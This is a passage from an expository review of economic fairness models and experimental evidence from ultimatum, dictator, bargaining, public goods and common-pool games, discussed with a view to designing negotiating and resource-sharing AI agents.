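For example, suppose the divider keeps 8 and gives 2, but could have chosen 5/5 or 2/8. In Rabin's model, the equitable payoff is 5, so kindness is (2 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, the outcome term is 2 − 8 = −6, and the intention factor is 1 because an equal split was available.

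Both models count the offer as unkind if the divider could have split the money equally, but they differ when an equal split was not possible. In Rabin's model, an 8/2 offer is kind if every alternative was worse for the recipient, but the students still rated it as slightly unkind. Falk and Fischbacher's model has the right sign in every row, but assigns the same value to the last three, where the ratings differ widely. Falk and Fischbacher chose their definition to fit these ratings, so the closer match is not an independent test. Rating an offer also costs the students no money, so laboratory tests such as those of Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) are needed to find out whether intentions change what people do.

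### From kindness to a refusal

To predict refusals, Falk and Fischbacher use a "reciprocation term", which measures how much a player's response raises or lowers the other player's expected payoff. They multiply this term by the kindness the player has received and by ρ (rho), the strength of the player's wish to reciprocate, then add the result to the player's own payoff.

Set the sum at 1 and suppose that the proposer offers 0.2, expecting the responder to accept with probability p. The proposer then expects to end up ahead by 0.6p on average, so the kindness of the offer is −0.6p times the intention factor. Refusing costs the responder 0.2 and costs the proposer 0.8. The responder is therefore indifferent when

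0.2 = ρ × (intention factor) × 0.6p × 0.8.

With ρ = 2 and a proposer who had a reasonable alternative, p is 0.21, so the responder refuses about four times out of five. If the proposer had no alternative and the responder's ε is 0.2, the offer is not unkind enough to refuse even when acceptance is certain, so the responder always accepts.

The responder refuses only some of the time because the unkindness of the offer depends on what the proposer expects. If the proposer were sure the offer would be accepted, it would be an attempt to take 80%, and this responder would rather refuse. The responder would rather accept if the proposer were sure of refusal, because the offer would then not be an attempt to take anything. The responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing only when the proposer expects acceptance with some probability between these extremes.

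The same model implies that a selfish proposer who faces this responder should offer 36%, the smallest share that the responder is sure to accept. It also allows dictators to give between nothing and half of the sum, which the linear inequity-aversion formula does not. A dictator gives ½ × (1 − 1/(ερ)) of the sum if that is positive, so a dictator with ερ = 2 gives a quarter.

Reciprocity and inequity aversion also imply different reasons for punishing. An inequity-averse person pays to punish someone only if doing so narrows a gap between their payoffs. A reciprocal person may pay even if the punishment costs them as much as it takes from the other person, which leaves the gap unchanged.

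### Why these models are hard to compute

An agent that uses these models has to estimate what a person thinks the agent expects them to do. It can observe the person's offers and refusals, but not these beliefs.

Rabin uses an example to show why a table of payoffs cannot capture the effect of beliefs about intentions. Two people want to spend the evening together, but he prefers the opera and she prefers a boxing match. Suppose he thinks she will go to the boxing match. If he also thinks she expects him there, he has no reason to resent her choice and joins her. If he thinks she expects him to be at the opera, he concludes that she is spoiling her own evening to spoil his, and he may go to the opera out of resentment. His preferred response changes even though he expects her to make the same choice in both cases, so no fixed set of payoffs for the four combinations of choices can represent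 his preferences.

The models can also have several equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Rabin multiplies all these payoffs by X to vary the stakes. If both players expect cooperation, each sees the other as giving up 2X to be kind, which the model scores as a kindness of ½. Cooperating is then worth 4X + 0.75 and defecting is worth 6X + 0.25, so both cooperate if X is below a quarter. If both expect defection, each sees the other as unkind, and defecting is better at any stakes. Even an agent that knew both players' preferences exactly would not know which outcome to expect.

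Making two agents reciprocal does not guarantee that they will cooperate. Rabin proves that, if the measure of kindness has no sudden jumps, every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind to the other. A player can gain materially by being unkind to a kind partner but never by being kind, because kindness in this model requires a sacrifice.

Falk and Fischbacher extend reciprocity to games in which players take turns, but they judge kindness by the beliefs players hold at the start of the game and assume that each player knows the other's ε and ρ. Their intention factor also jumps from ε to 1 as soon as a slightly better alternative exists, so some games have no equilibrium unless the jump is smoothed.

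Rabin's model covers only two players who know all the payoffs. It does apply to games that are not zero-sum, such as the prisoner's dilemma, although De Jong and colleagues say that it covers only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Rabin himself points out a more serious gap. Suppose someone leaves money in a joint project, trusting a partner to share the larger profit later. The model does not count this as kind, because the person hopes to gain from it, so in the model the partner has no reason to share. Rabin finds it plausible, though, that people would reward such trust.

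The main finding is that people judge a low offer less harshly if nothing better was possible. An agent can use this without solving for an equilibrium, by explaining what limits it when it has to make a low offer. But a selfish agent then has a reason to hide its better options, so people will need some way to check whether its explanation is true.

### Claims and need

Even when nobody's intentions are in doubt, people may think that one party should get more. De Jong, Tuyls and colleagues (2008) proposed this as a separate motive for fairness, alongside inequity aversion and reciprocity, and called it priority awareness. In the model, a party's claim is a single number called its priority, p. In place of the actual payoff x, the person considers a perceived payoff:

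perceived payoff = (w/p) × x + (1 − w) × x.

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much attention the person pays to the priority. The perceived payoffs replace the actual ones in the inequity-aversion formula. A person with a high priority perceives a given payoff as smaller, so they need a larger one to feel equally treated.

Suppose one person has a priority of 1, the other has a priority of 4, and both give priorities full weight (w = 1). If the first gets 20 out of 100 and the second gets 80, both perceive a payoff of 20, so the split seems equal to them.

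Priorities also change which offers people will refuse. Without them, a responder with alpha = 0.6 accepts any offer of at least 27% of the sum. The same responder requires at least 60% when their priority is 4 and the proposer's is 1, but only 9% when the priorities are reversed.

De Jong and colleagues developed the idea after a survey about a robot that fetches goods in a shop. They asked 50 staff and students where on a line between pickup points A and B the robot should wait so that "all customers will be satisfied". There was a 60% chance that a customer would want the item at A and a 40% chance that they would want the one at B. Waiting at A minimises the average delay, but only 5 of the 50 respondents put the robot there. Most placed it between A and the middle.

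To model this, the researchers treat the customers for each item as one party whose priority is the probability of a request. The line has a length of 2 and the customers stand at its midpoint. If the robot waits at distance a from A, customers for A wait a + 1 and customers for B wait 3 − a. The researchers define the payoffs as 4 minus the delay, which gives 3 − a and 1 + a. With full weight on priorities, the perceived payoffs are equal when

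(3 − a)/0.6 = (1 + a)/0.4,

so a = 0.6. This was also the most common answer, and most respondents chose a position between 0.6 and 0.8. Compared with waiting at A, it raises the average delay from 1.8 to 1.92, but cuts the longer of the two delays from 3 to 2.4.

The exact match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because it depends on defining the payoff as 4 minus the delay. The model would put the robot at 0.8 if the payoff were 3 minus the delay, and at 0.4 if it were 5 minus the delay. The question also asked people to satisfy everyone, which may have discouraged them from simply minimising the average. The survey does show that people wanted to favour the larger group without neglecting the smaller one.

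The researchers then surveyed students and staff at the University of Maastricht about hypothetical ultimatum games and received 160 usable answers. Respondents said what they would offer and what they would accept when the other player was equally wealthy, ten times richer or ten times poorer. The table shows the approximate average offers.

| Other player | Offer from €10 | Offer from €100,000 |
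|---|---|---|
| Ten times richer | 30% | 15% |
| Equally wealthy | 45% | 25% |
| Ten times poorer | 65% | 45% |

On average, respondents offered more to a poorer player, even though such a player might be more willing to accept a small sum. They also said they would accept their own offers. Priority awareness can explain offers above half, which inequity aversion alone cannot.

But it could also explain almost any offer between 50% and 91% to the poorer player, depending on the weight. If the poorer player has a priority of 10 and the richer player has 1, perceived payoffs are equal when the poorer player gets 91% at full weight, or 65% at a weight of about 0.5. For any weight between 0 and 1, the result also depends on the scale of the priorities. With w = 0.5, priorities of 1 and 4 lead to a 38/62 split, but priorities of ¼ and 1, which have the same ratio, lead to 29/71. An agent would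 have to learn the weights and the scale from people's choices before it could predict anything.

This survey involved no real money. The researchers argue that this made little difference, because offers to an equally wealthy player resembled those in earlier experiments. That comparison provides little evidence about offers from an imaginary €100,000. Their summary also gives a median offer of 50% for every level of wealth, which is impossible where the average was 15%, since a median of 50% would make the average at least 25%. They may have meant the most common offer.

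The model assumes that priorities are true and known to everybody. An online shop that sells express delivery knows which orders have priority, but an agent that says its principal is poor in a negotiation may be lying. De Jong and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that would let agents calculate their utilities without revealing their priorities. These methods keep the priorities private but do not verify that they are true.

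### Rules a designer can impose

A designer who does not want to model people's sense of fairness can use a rule that picks one of the available divisions. Besides the utilitarian and egalitarian rules described earlier, the best known is the Nash bargaining solution. It maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if there is no deal. In bargaining, the egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of these gains, while the utilitarian rule maximises the total payoff.

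Suppose that agents A and B are dividing time on a computer. All of the time would be worth 100 to A or 50 to B, part of the time is worth the corresponding fraction, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. If they use all of the time, their payoffs satisfy

uA/100 + uB/50 = 1.

If A gets a fraction t of the time, the payoffs are 100t and 50(1 − t). Their product is 5,000 × t(1 − t), which is largest when t is one half. The payoffs are equal when t is one third. Their sum is 50 + 50t, which is largest when A gets everything.

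| Rule | A's share of the time | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Egalitarian | 1/3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A and B could both say they want an even split. In this example, the Nash solution divides the time evenly and the egalitarian solution divides the benefit evenly.

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules assume that A's units of payoff are comparable with B's. This is reasonable if both are in dollars, but not if they are scores on each party's private scale of satisfaction. If B's scale ran to 100 instead of 50, the egalitarian rule would give B half of the time rather than two thirds, even though B's preferences were the same. The Nash solution would give B half of the time on either scale.

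A different weakness of the Nash solution is that a party can end up worse off when the available payoffs improve. Like the egalitarian solution, it also favors whoever has the better alternative to a deal. If A could get 20 without a deal, A's share of the time would rise from 50% to 60% under the Nash solution, and from 33% to 47% under the egalitarian one. Whether that is fair depends on how A got the alternative.

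*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses the Nash solution as the standard for AI negotiators, partly because rational players who take turns making offers approach this division anyway. It also warns that a model trained to imitate past deals will copy the imbalances of power in them. An arbiter that both sides trust could apply the solution directly, but without one, each side must choose its own rule.

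### When fair agents cannot agree

Suppose agent A insists on its share under the Nash solution and agent B on its share under the egalitarian one. A claims half of the time and B claims two thirds. The claims add up to seven sixths, so there is no deal and both get nothing. Each agent is applying a recognised standard of fairness, but any division that gave both some time would have left both better off.

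Whether the claims conflict depends on which agent follows which rule. If A followed the egalitarian rule and B followed the Nash solution, A would claim a third of the time and B would claim half, leaving a sixth unused. The claims conflict when each agent follows the rule that favours it, which is also the rule its principal has a reason to choose.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this problem normative disagreement. They consider principals who train agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a standard. Many tests of cooperation between learning agents use games like the prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation. In bargaining, several outcomes count as cooperation, and the parties disagree about which is best.

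Their simplest example has two players who must choose the same option to get anything. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays 2 each. The utilitarian rule selects the first and the egalitarian rule selects the second. Tossing a coin between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the players' expected payoffs. If the payoffs were symmetric, say 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, every rule that treats the players alike would recommend the coin toss, so the problem arises only when the players' positions differ. All such rules would still exclude some outcomes, such as payoffs of 1 and 11 when 15 and 10 are available.

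Stastny and colleagues tested the argument by training agents separately and then pairing them. The agents cooperated according to a given rule and punished a partner that broke it. In games with a single cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they followed the same rule and much worse if they followed different ones.

In one of these games, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They earned the largest total payoff by cooperating to collect certain coins, but one agent gained more from these than the other. Some agents followed the utilitarian rule. Others followed an inequity-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty for unequal payoffs, so the agent that gains less may take some other coins for itself. A utilitarian partner could mistake this for cheating and punish it.

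Utilitarian pairs scored 0.82 and inequity-averse pairs scored 0.95 on a scale where 0 is breakdown and 1 is the best result under at least one of the rules. A pair with one agent of each type scored 0.12, but it scored 0.92 when the rules were swapped between the two positions. The computer-time example suggests that this is because a clash is likely only if each agent's rule favours its own position.

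Their remedy is an agent that accepts several rules. It starts with one and watches its partner. If the partner seems to be following another rule on the agent's list, the agent picks again at random from that list. It punishes only conduct that fits none of its rules. In the mixed pair that scored 0.12, making the inequity-averse agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the utilitarian agent flexible raised it to 0.91.

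A flexible agent is at a disadvantage because it ends up following a stubborn partner's rule. If B accepts both the Nash and the egalitarian solutions while A accepts only the Nash solution, B gets 25 instead of 33.3. Each principal therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, but if both do, the deal fails.

Stastny and colleagues show that no design completely avoids this trade-off. If neither agent can be exploited and they follow different rules, each can get at most the lower of its payoffs under the two rules. For A and B, that is 33.3 and 25, which wastes a sixth of the time. The enforcement mechanism that *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* recommends would not solve this problem, because it would hold each agent more reliably to its own rule even when the rules conflict.

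Principals could avoid the problem by agreeing on a rule before they deploy their agents. Failing that, the agents could compromise, for example by tossing a coin to choose between the two rules. In the computer-time example, this would give expected payoffs of 41.7 and 29.2 and waste nothing. However, the agents might also disagree about whether a coin toss is fair. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles a rule should satisfy, in the hope that this will resolve their initial disagreement.

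The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs. All these remedies are harder to apply when agents do not, because an agent may then gain by lying. Which lie works depends on the rule. If B claimed that all of the time was worth only 25 to it, the egalitarian rule would give B 80% of the time instead of 67%. The Nash solution would still give B half, since it does not depend on the scale of B's payoffs, but A could get 60% by falsely claiming to have an alternative worth 20.

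## What experiments with people show, game by game

The models in the last two sections make different predictions, and economists have tested many of them by paying people to play the games. The results show which divisions people propose, accept and refuse, but not which rule of fair division is right. They are most useful to an agent that predicts what other people consider fair, though designers can also compare an agent's own preferences with them. Most participants were university students, so "human" behaviour in a benchmark often means the behaviour of students in one or two countries.

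### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the sum and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Refusal rates varied much more between studies than offers did. Of the results, 28 came from the United States, and in 64% of them the participants were mainly students of economics or business.

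Most papers did not report how much offers varied within a study, so an agent can't tell whether an average of 40% means that everyone offered 40%, or that most people offered half and a few offered almost nothing. The refusal rate also covers only the offers that proposers chose to make, few of which were very low, so it doesn't show how often people refuse an offer of 10%, which an agent would need to know before making one.

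*Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, a brain-imaging study, reports refusals at several levels of offer. The researchers compared participants' personality scores with norms for Dutch female students, which suggests that the participants were Dutch female students too. The last column of the table shows the amount the proposer would keep multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

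| Offer out of €10 | Refused | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 88.1% | €1.07 |
| €2 | 75.8% | €1.94 |
| €3 | 56.7% | €3.03 |
| €5 | 5.1% | €4.75 |

With these refusal rates, the even split earns the proposer the most of the four offers, so even a selfish proposer would offer half, as in the earlier calculation.

To find out how much individuals differ, experimenters can use the "strategy method", in which responders say in advance which offers they would accept. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital copies of over 2,000 people, includes a hypothetical ultimatum game with $5 to split. Participants accept or refuse each of the six whole-dollar offers from $0 to $5. The dataset summarises the answers as a probability of acceptance, so someone who refuses $0 and $1 gets the same score as someone who refuses $0 and $5, although the second person objects to being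 given too much.

*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) uses finer steps and real decisions by 136 people, mainly students, at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In each of six games, proposers choose between a 50/50 split and an unequal one, which ranges from 60/40 to 85/15. A refusal leaves both players with 10 instead of nothing. Under the inequity-aversion formula, a responder refuses a share x of the 100 when alpha is above (x − 10)/(100 − 2x). A person who refuses 85/15 but accepts 80/20 has an alpha between 0.07 and 0.17, and one who refuses even 60/40 has an alpha above 1.5. If the formula is right, an agent could use such a series of questions to estimate one person's preferences.

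A person's threshold also depends on circumstances that the formula omits. In *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making*, participants refused more unfair offers from a group they expected to be generous than from a group they expected to be mean, but expectations made no such difference when offers were fair. The review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* describes an experiment in which people refused unequal offers more often when they had worked to earn the sum. An agent that learned thresholds from games played with unearned money might therefore offer too little when the other party had helped create the gains.

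### Larger sums

Linear inequity aversion implies that the size of the sum doesn't affect whether a person refuses a given share of it. Someone who refuses 20% of $10 should also refuse 20% of $10,000. Rabin's model implies fewer refusals as the stakes rise. Falk and Fischbacher's model implies more, if the strength of reciprocity stays constant. Doubling the sum doubles the money a responder gives up by refusing, but it quadruples the satisfaction of refusing, because the unkindness of the offer and the harm done by refusing both double.

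Across ordinary laboratory sums, the amount at stake hardly affects what proposers offer. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. Higher stakes reduced ultimatum offers by 0.02 standard deviations and dictator offers by 0.14. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, the share offered fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest sum, 0.0035% of a country's annual income per person, and the largest, 17.6%.

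Refusals are harder to study at high stakes because proposers rarely make low offers. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) therefore nudged proposers towards low offers. They ran the game in villages in Northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410), and found that people were less likely to refuse the same percentage of a larger sum. According to a summary in *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), villagers refused more than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was about a year's income.

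This pattern fits Rabin's model better than the other two. It also limits what an agent can learn from students playing for $10. Their refusals may be a reasonable guide to how people behave in a dispute over a month's pay, but probably not in the sale of a house.

### Which people?

The best-known evidence of cultural differences comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Among 21 Machiguenga in the Peruvian Amazon, he found an average offer of 26%, according to Oosterbeek and colleagues. Only one person refused (4.8%). *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) then reported on games in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, and no society followed the selfish prediction.

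People's reasons for refusing or accepting offers also seem to differ between societies. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) summarises several of the results. Among the Tsimané of Bolivia, nobody refused even low offers. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of a fifth or less. The Aché of Paraguay most often offered half and refused nothing, and outside the experiment they divide meat equally among all households, whoever caught it. If Aché responders would have accepted less, fear of refusal would not explain the offers well, but there were so few low offers that it is hard to know whether they would have.

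In two societies in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Gnau, some people offered more than half, and responders often refused these offers. Henrich and colleagues connect this with a local custom in which accepting a large gift obliges the recipient to repay it. None of the models described earlier predicts such refusals, because an offer above half is kind and leaves the responder ahead.

National differences among students are less clear. One comparison found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that most such studies sampled one city in each country, so the results may reflect differences between cities. In their combined data, responders' behavior differed between world regions but proposers' did not, and almost none of the cultural traits they tested explained the differences. *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability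 Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (2024) reports that Lin and colleagues (2020) found consistent patterns across regions in classroom games played around the world on the teaching platform MobLab. Students who take economics classes on the same platform may be more alike than the populations around them.

### Giving without fear of refusal

The difference between ultimatum and dictator offers estimates how much of an ultimatum offer is due to fear of refusal. *Social preferences across different populations*, by Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, pooled 96 results from ultimatum games and 144 from dictator games, all anonymous and played for real money with randomly assigned roles. The average offer was 41.5% in the ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game.

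The gap was larger in richer countries. The table shows Cochard and colleagues' estimates for the least and most developed countries in the data, ranked by an index of income, poverty and human development.

| Country | Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed | 42.5% | 36.5% | 6.0 points |
| Most developed | 38.3% | 20.6% | 17.7 points |

Fear of refusal would account for almost half of the ultimatum offer in the most developed countries and about a seventh in the least developed. In the least developed countries, the difference between ultimatum and dictator offers is not statistically significant, though it could still be real. Experimenters in poorer countries were also less likely to use laboratories, and Cochard and colleagues found that dictators gave about six points less in the laboratory than in the field. After the researchers allowed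 for this, dictator offers were still lower in more developed countries, while ultimatum offers did not vary significantly with development.

Few people in dictator experiments give close to the average amount. In an earlier analysis by Engel (2011), which Larney and colleagues cite, people gave 28.3% of the money on average, but 36% of them gave nothing. The other 64% must have given about 44% on average. If every agent in a population gave 28%, the population would match the human mean, but no agent would behave like either group.

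It is doubtful that this giving reflects a preference about payoffs. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007), 71% of dictators gave something when they could give away any part of $5. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, 35% gave something, and when they could take up to $5, about 10% did. *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (Bardsley, 2008) likewise found that options to take money made people less willing to give it. Bardsley suggested that dictators may give because the experiment seems to be about giving.

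These results are a problem for any model based only on final payoffs. If dictators prefer giving $2 to giving nothing, adding an option to take $1 should not make them switch to giving nothing. Selfish dictators might take the dollar, but they would not have given anything without that option either. Reciprocity does not explain the change, because the recipient has done nothing kind or unkind. More plausibly, people infer from the available options what a decent person would do, and keeping their own money seems more decent when they could also take someone else's.

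The criticism means that a dictator game with one set of options is a poor measure of how much an agent, or a person, values equality. It does not imply that the dictators were entirely selfish, since many who could take money took less than the maximum. People also give less when they have earned the money, which is why Larney and colleagues excluded studies in which dictators had earned the sum.

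### The same offer with different alternatives

A responder who cares only about payoffs should treat an 8/2 offer the same whatever else the proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) with 90 students in Zurich. In each of four small ultimatum games, the proposer chose between 8/2 and one alternative, which differed from game to game. In one game, the alternative was also 8/2, so the proposer had no real choice.

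| Proposer's alternative (proposer/responder) | Refusals of 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| 8/2 | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

Inequity aversion predicts the same refusal rate in every row. The actual rates differ by a factor of five, so people's refusals depend on more than the gap between payoffs. The differences also confirm, with real money, the pattern in the survey that Falk and Fischbacher used to build their model.

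Intentions do not explain every refusal, however. When the proposer had no choice, the offer revealed no intention, yet 18% of people still refused it. Rabin's model implies that nobody would, and it does not explain why people refused the offer much more often when the alternative was 5/5 than when it was 2/8. Falk and Fischbacher's model accounts for both findings, but not for the differences between the bottom three rows.

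*Fairness overrides reputation* replicated this ordering. Participants refused an 8/2 offer significantly more often when the alternative was 5/5 than in any of the other games. They also refused it more often when the alternative was 2/8 than when it was 8/2 or 10/0.

Another variation, the impunity game, tests whether people refuse offers in order to affect the proposer. A responder who refuses gives up their own share, but the proposer still keeps theirs. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. The proposers did not know which game they were playing, so their intentions were the same in both.

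Both inequity aversion and reciprocity predict this drop, since refusing in the impunity game widens the gap and punishes no one. If people refused mainly to express anger or to keep their self-respect, they would have the same reason to refuse in both games. The remaining 6.5% may have had such a motive. For an agent that predicts refusals, the result means a low offer is risky mainly when the other party can make the agent's side lose something by refusing.

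### Even splits in the Nash demand game

When two people claim shares at the same time, they usually split the sum evenly. De Jong and colleagues cite four studies with this result, published between 1974 and 1995. Selfish players who expect others to claim half would also claim half, so the result doesn't by itself show a taste for fairness. Suppose 90% of people claim 50 out of 100 and the other 10% claim 60. A claim of 50 succeeds nine times out of ten and earns 45 on average. A claim of 40 always succeeds but earns only 40, and a claim of 60 always fails because the two claims total more than 100.

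Half is a "focal point", a choice that stands out enough for people to settle on it without talking. An agent that always claims half may therefore have fairness preferences, follow a rule of equal shares, or be good at predicting what others will claim. The game cannot distinguish between these explanations when the players' positions are identical.

Bargaining experiments are more informative when the same units are worth different amounts to the two sides. In *Two-Person Bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974), pairs of people talked face to face about how to divide chips that were worth twice as much to one player as to the other. They chose the egalitarian solution, giving more chips to the player whose chips were worth less so that both earned the same amount of money. The Nash solution would have divided the chips equally, as it did the computer time in the earlier example.

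Whether people equalise shares or expected winnings depends on what they know about each other's prizes. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining*, had pairs divide lottery tickets for prizes of different sizes. When players knew only their own prize, they tended to divide the tickets equally. When both players knew both prizes, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, which meant more tickets for the player with the smaller prize. An agent that reveals how much a deal is worth to its principal may therefore change what the other side considers an even split.

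### Paying into a common fund

In public goods games, people at first contribute more than the selfish prediction. Ledyard's 1995 survey of the research reports that contributions typically start at between 40% and 60% of what players have and decline over repeated rounds.

The decline could mean that players are selfish but take time to understand the game. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001) provides evidence for another explanation. They asked 44 Swiss students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others in their group. About half would contribute more if the others did, while about 30% would contribute nothing regardless of what the others did. Even the first group usually planned to contribute somewhat less than the others' average.

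Such a mixture is enough to make cooperation collapse, even if nobody's preferences change. If half of the players match the previous round's average contribution and the rest contribute nothing, the average halves every round. Actual declines are slower.

Conditional contributions fit inequity aversion and reciprocity but are harder to reconcile with a pure concern for the total payoff. Suppose four players each get back 40 cents for every dollar anyone contributes. Contributing a dollar then costs a player 60 cents and gives the other three $1.20 in total, whether or not they contribute too. Someone who cared only about their own payoff and the total would therefore make the same choice in either case.

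Contributions recover when players can pay to reduce each other's earnings, as in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt analysed. People also punish when doing so cannot reduce inequality. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) made each unit of punishment cost the punisher as much as it took from the target. Many contributors still punished free riders, although this left the gap between them unchanged. Reciprocity, unlike inequity aversion, predicts such punishment.

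The effect of punishment varies from place to place. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and each token spent on punishment took three from the player punished. Average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen without punishment, and from 5.7 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston with it.

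Much of the difference came from people who punished others for contributing at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Athens and Muscat, among other cities. It was more frequent where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. Inequity aversion cannot explain why a free rider would pay to punish a contributor, who has already earned less. Revenge for earlier punishment may explain part of this behavior. An agent that learned about punishment from students in Boston would wrongly expect sanctions to produce cooperation in Athens.

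### Using a shared resource

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, studied the overuse of a common-pool resource with students at Indiana University. Eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a private account, which paid 5 cents a token, and the shared resource. If they put X tokens into the resource altogether, it paid 23X − 0.25X² cents, which they shared in proportion to their tokens. The gain from using the resource rather than the private account was therefore

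23X − 0.25X² − 5X = 18X − 0.25X².

The group's gain is largest, at 324 cents, when the group puts in 36 tokens. A selfish player ignores the losses that an extra token causes the others, so in equilibrium each player puts in 8, for a total of 64. The gain is then 128 cents, or 40% of the maximum. It falls to zero at 72 tokens.

Players who had 25 tokens each did worse than this, achieving only about 21% of the maximum gain. They used the resource more heavily than selfish players would in equilibrium, which no preference for equality or cooperation would explain. More likely, they misjudged what the others would do or tried to outguess them. An agent with fairness preferences could make the same mistake.

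Talking helped a great deal, even though nobody could enforce the players' agreements. When groups could talk before every round, they achieved about 73% of the maximum. When they could fine each other but not talk, they achieved about 37%, and only 9% after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them. Groups that could talk and then chose their own system of fines achieved about 93%, or 90% after costs. If all players were selfish and expected the others to be selfish too, promises to hold back would change nothing, because each player would gain by breaking them.

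In these experiments, the resource returned to its original state each round. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) used a resource that regrew according to how much the players had left. Costly punishment alone did not increase the harvest there either, but communication did. A resource-sharing agent's ability to make and keep agreements with other users may matter more than the exact weight it places on inequality.

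### One person in several games

Most of the comparisons so far are between different groups of people. *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports an experiment in which the same British university students played an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. The researchers estimated each person's alpha from the offers they refused in the ultimatum game and beta from their choices in the dictator game, then used both to predict that person's other decisions.

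The inequity aversion model predicted group behaviour fairly well but individual behaviour much less well. People who refused low offers were often not those who gave generously or cooperated. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person. This agrees with the earlier evidence that alpha estimated from refused offers does not predict other choices.

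The result limits what an agent can infer from one interaction. An agent that sees a customer reject an unfair price cannot conclude that the customer would share a windfall. A test in a single game also cannot establish that an agent's fairness resembles a person's. An agent with an acceptance threshold might refuse the same offers people do, but behave quite differently from them when it divides money or draws on a shared resource.

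An agent that uses the same alpha and beta in every game will make choices that are more closely related across games than a typical person's. A principal might well prefer this, because a consistent delegate is easier to supervise, but a designer who wants a realistic stand-in for a person should take the difference into account.

### What each game can tell apart

The table lists the games in rows and four kinds of preferences in columns. The column for preferences about the worst-off player's payoff and the total payoff uses Charness and Rabin's formula without its term for punishing bad behaviour. The reciprocity column uses Falk and Fischbacher's model.

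| Situation | Selfish | Inequity aversion | Worst-off and total | Reciprocity | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ultimatum offer | Accept | Refuse below a threshold | Accept | Refuse if unkind | Often refuse |
| Dictator game | Give nothing | Give nothing or half | Give nothing or half | Give anything up to half | Give about 28% on average, and 36% give nothing |
| 8/2 offer with different alternatives | Accept | Same refusals each time | Accept | More refusals if 5/5 was possible | 9% to 44% refuse |
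| Unfair offer in the impunity game | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | 6.5% refuse |
| Nash demand game | Many equilibria | Many equilibria | Many equilibria | Many equilibria | Even split |
| Public goods, no punishment | Pay nothing | May pay if others do | May pay even if others do not | May pay if others do | Pay about half, then less |
| Punishment that leaves the gap unchanged | None | None | None | Punish free riders | Many punish free riders |

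The ultimatum game distinguishes selfish responders from those who dislike inequality or unkindness, but only versions that vary the proposer's alternatives distinguish the two dislikes from each other. The table omits common-pool experiments because their results depend so much on forecasts and communication that we can infer little from them about which of these preferences people have. The models do not differ in the Nash demand game.

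No column matches how people behave in every row, partly because each column describes one kind of person and real groups are mixtures. A mixture of selfish and reciprocal people would fit most of the table, but not the refusals in the impunity game or the effect of adding options to take money.

### What a humanlike agent would have to reproduce

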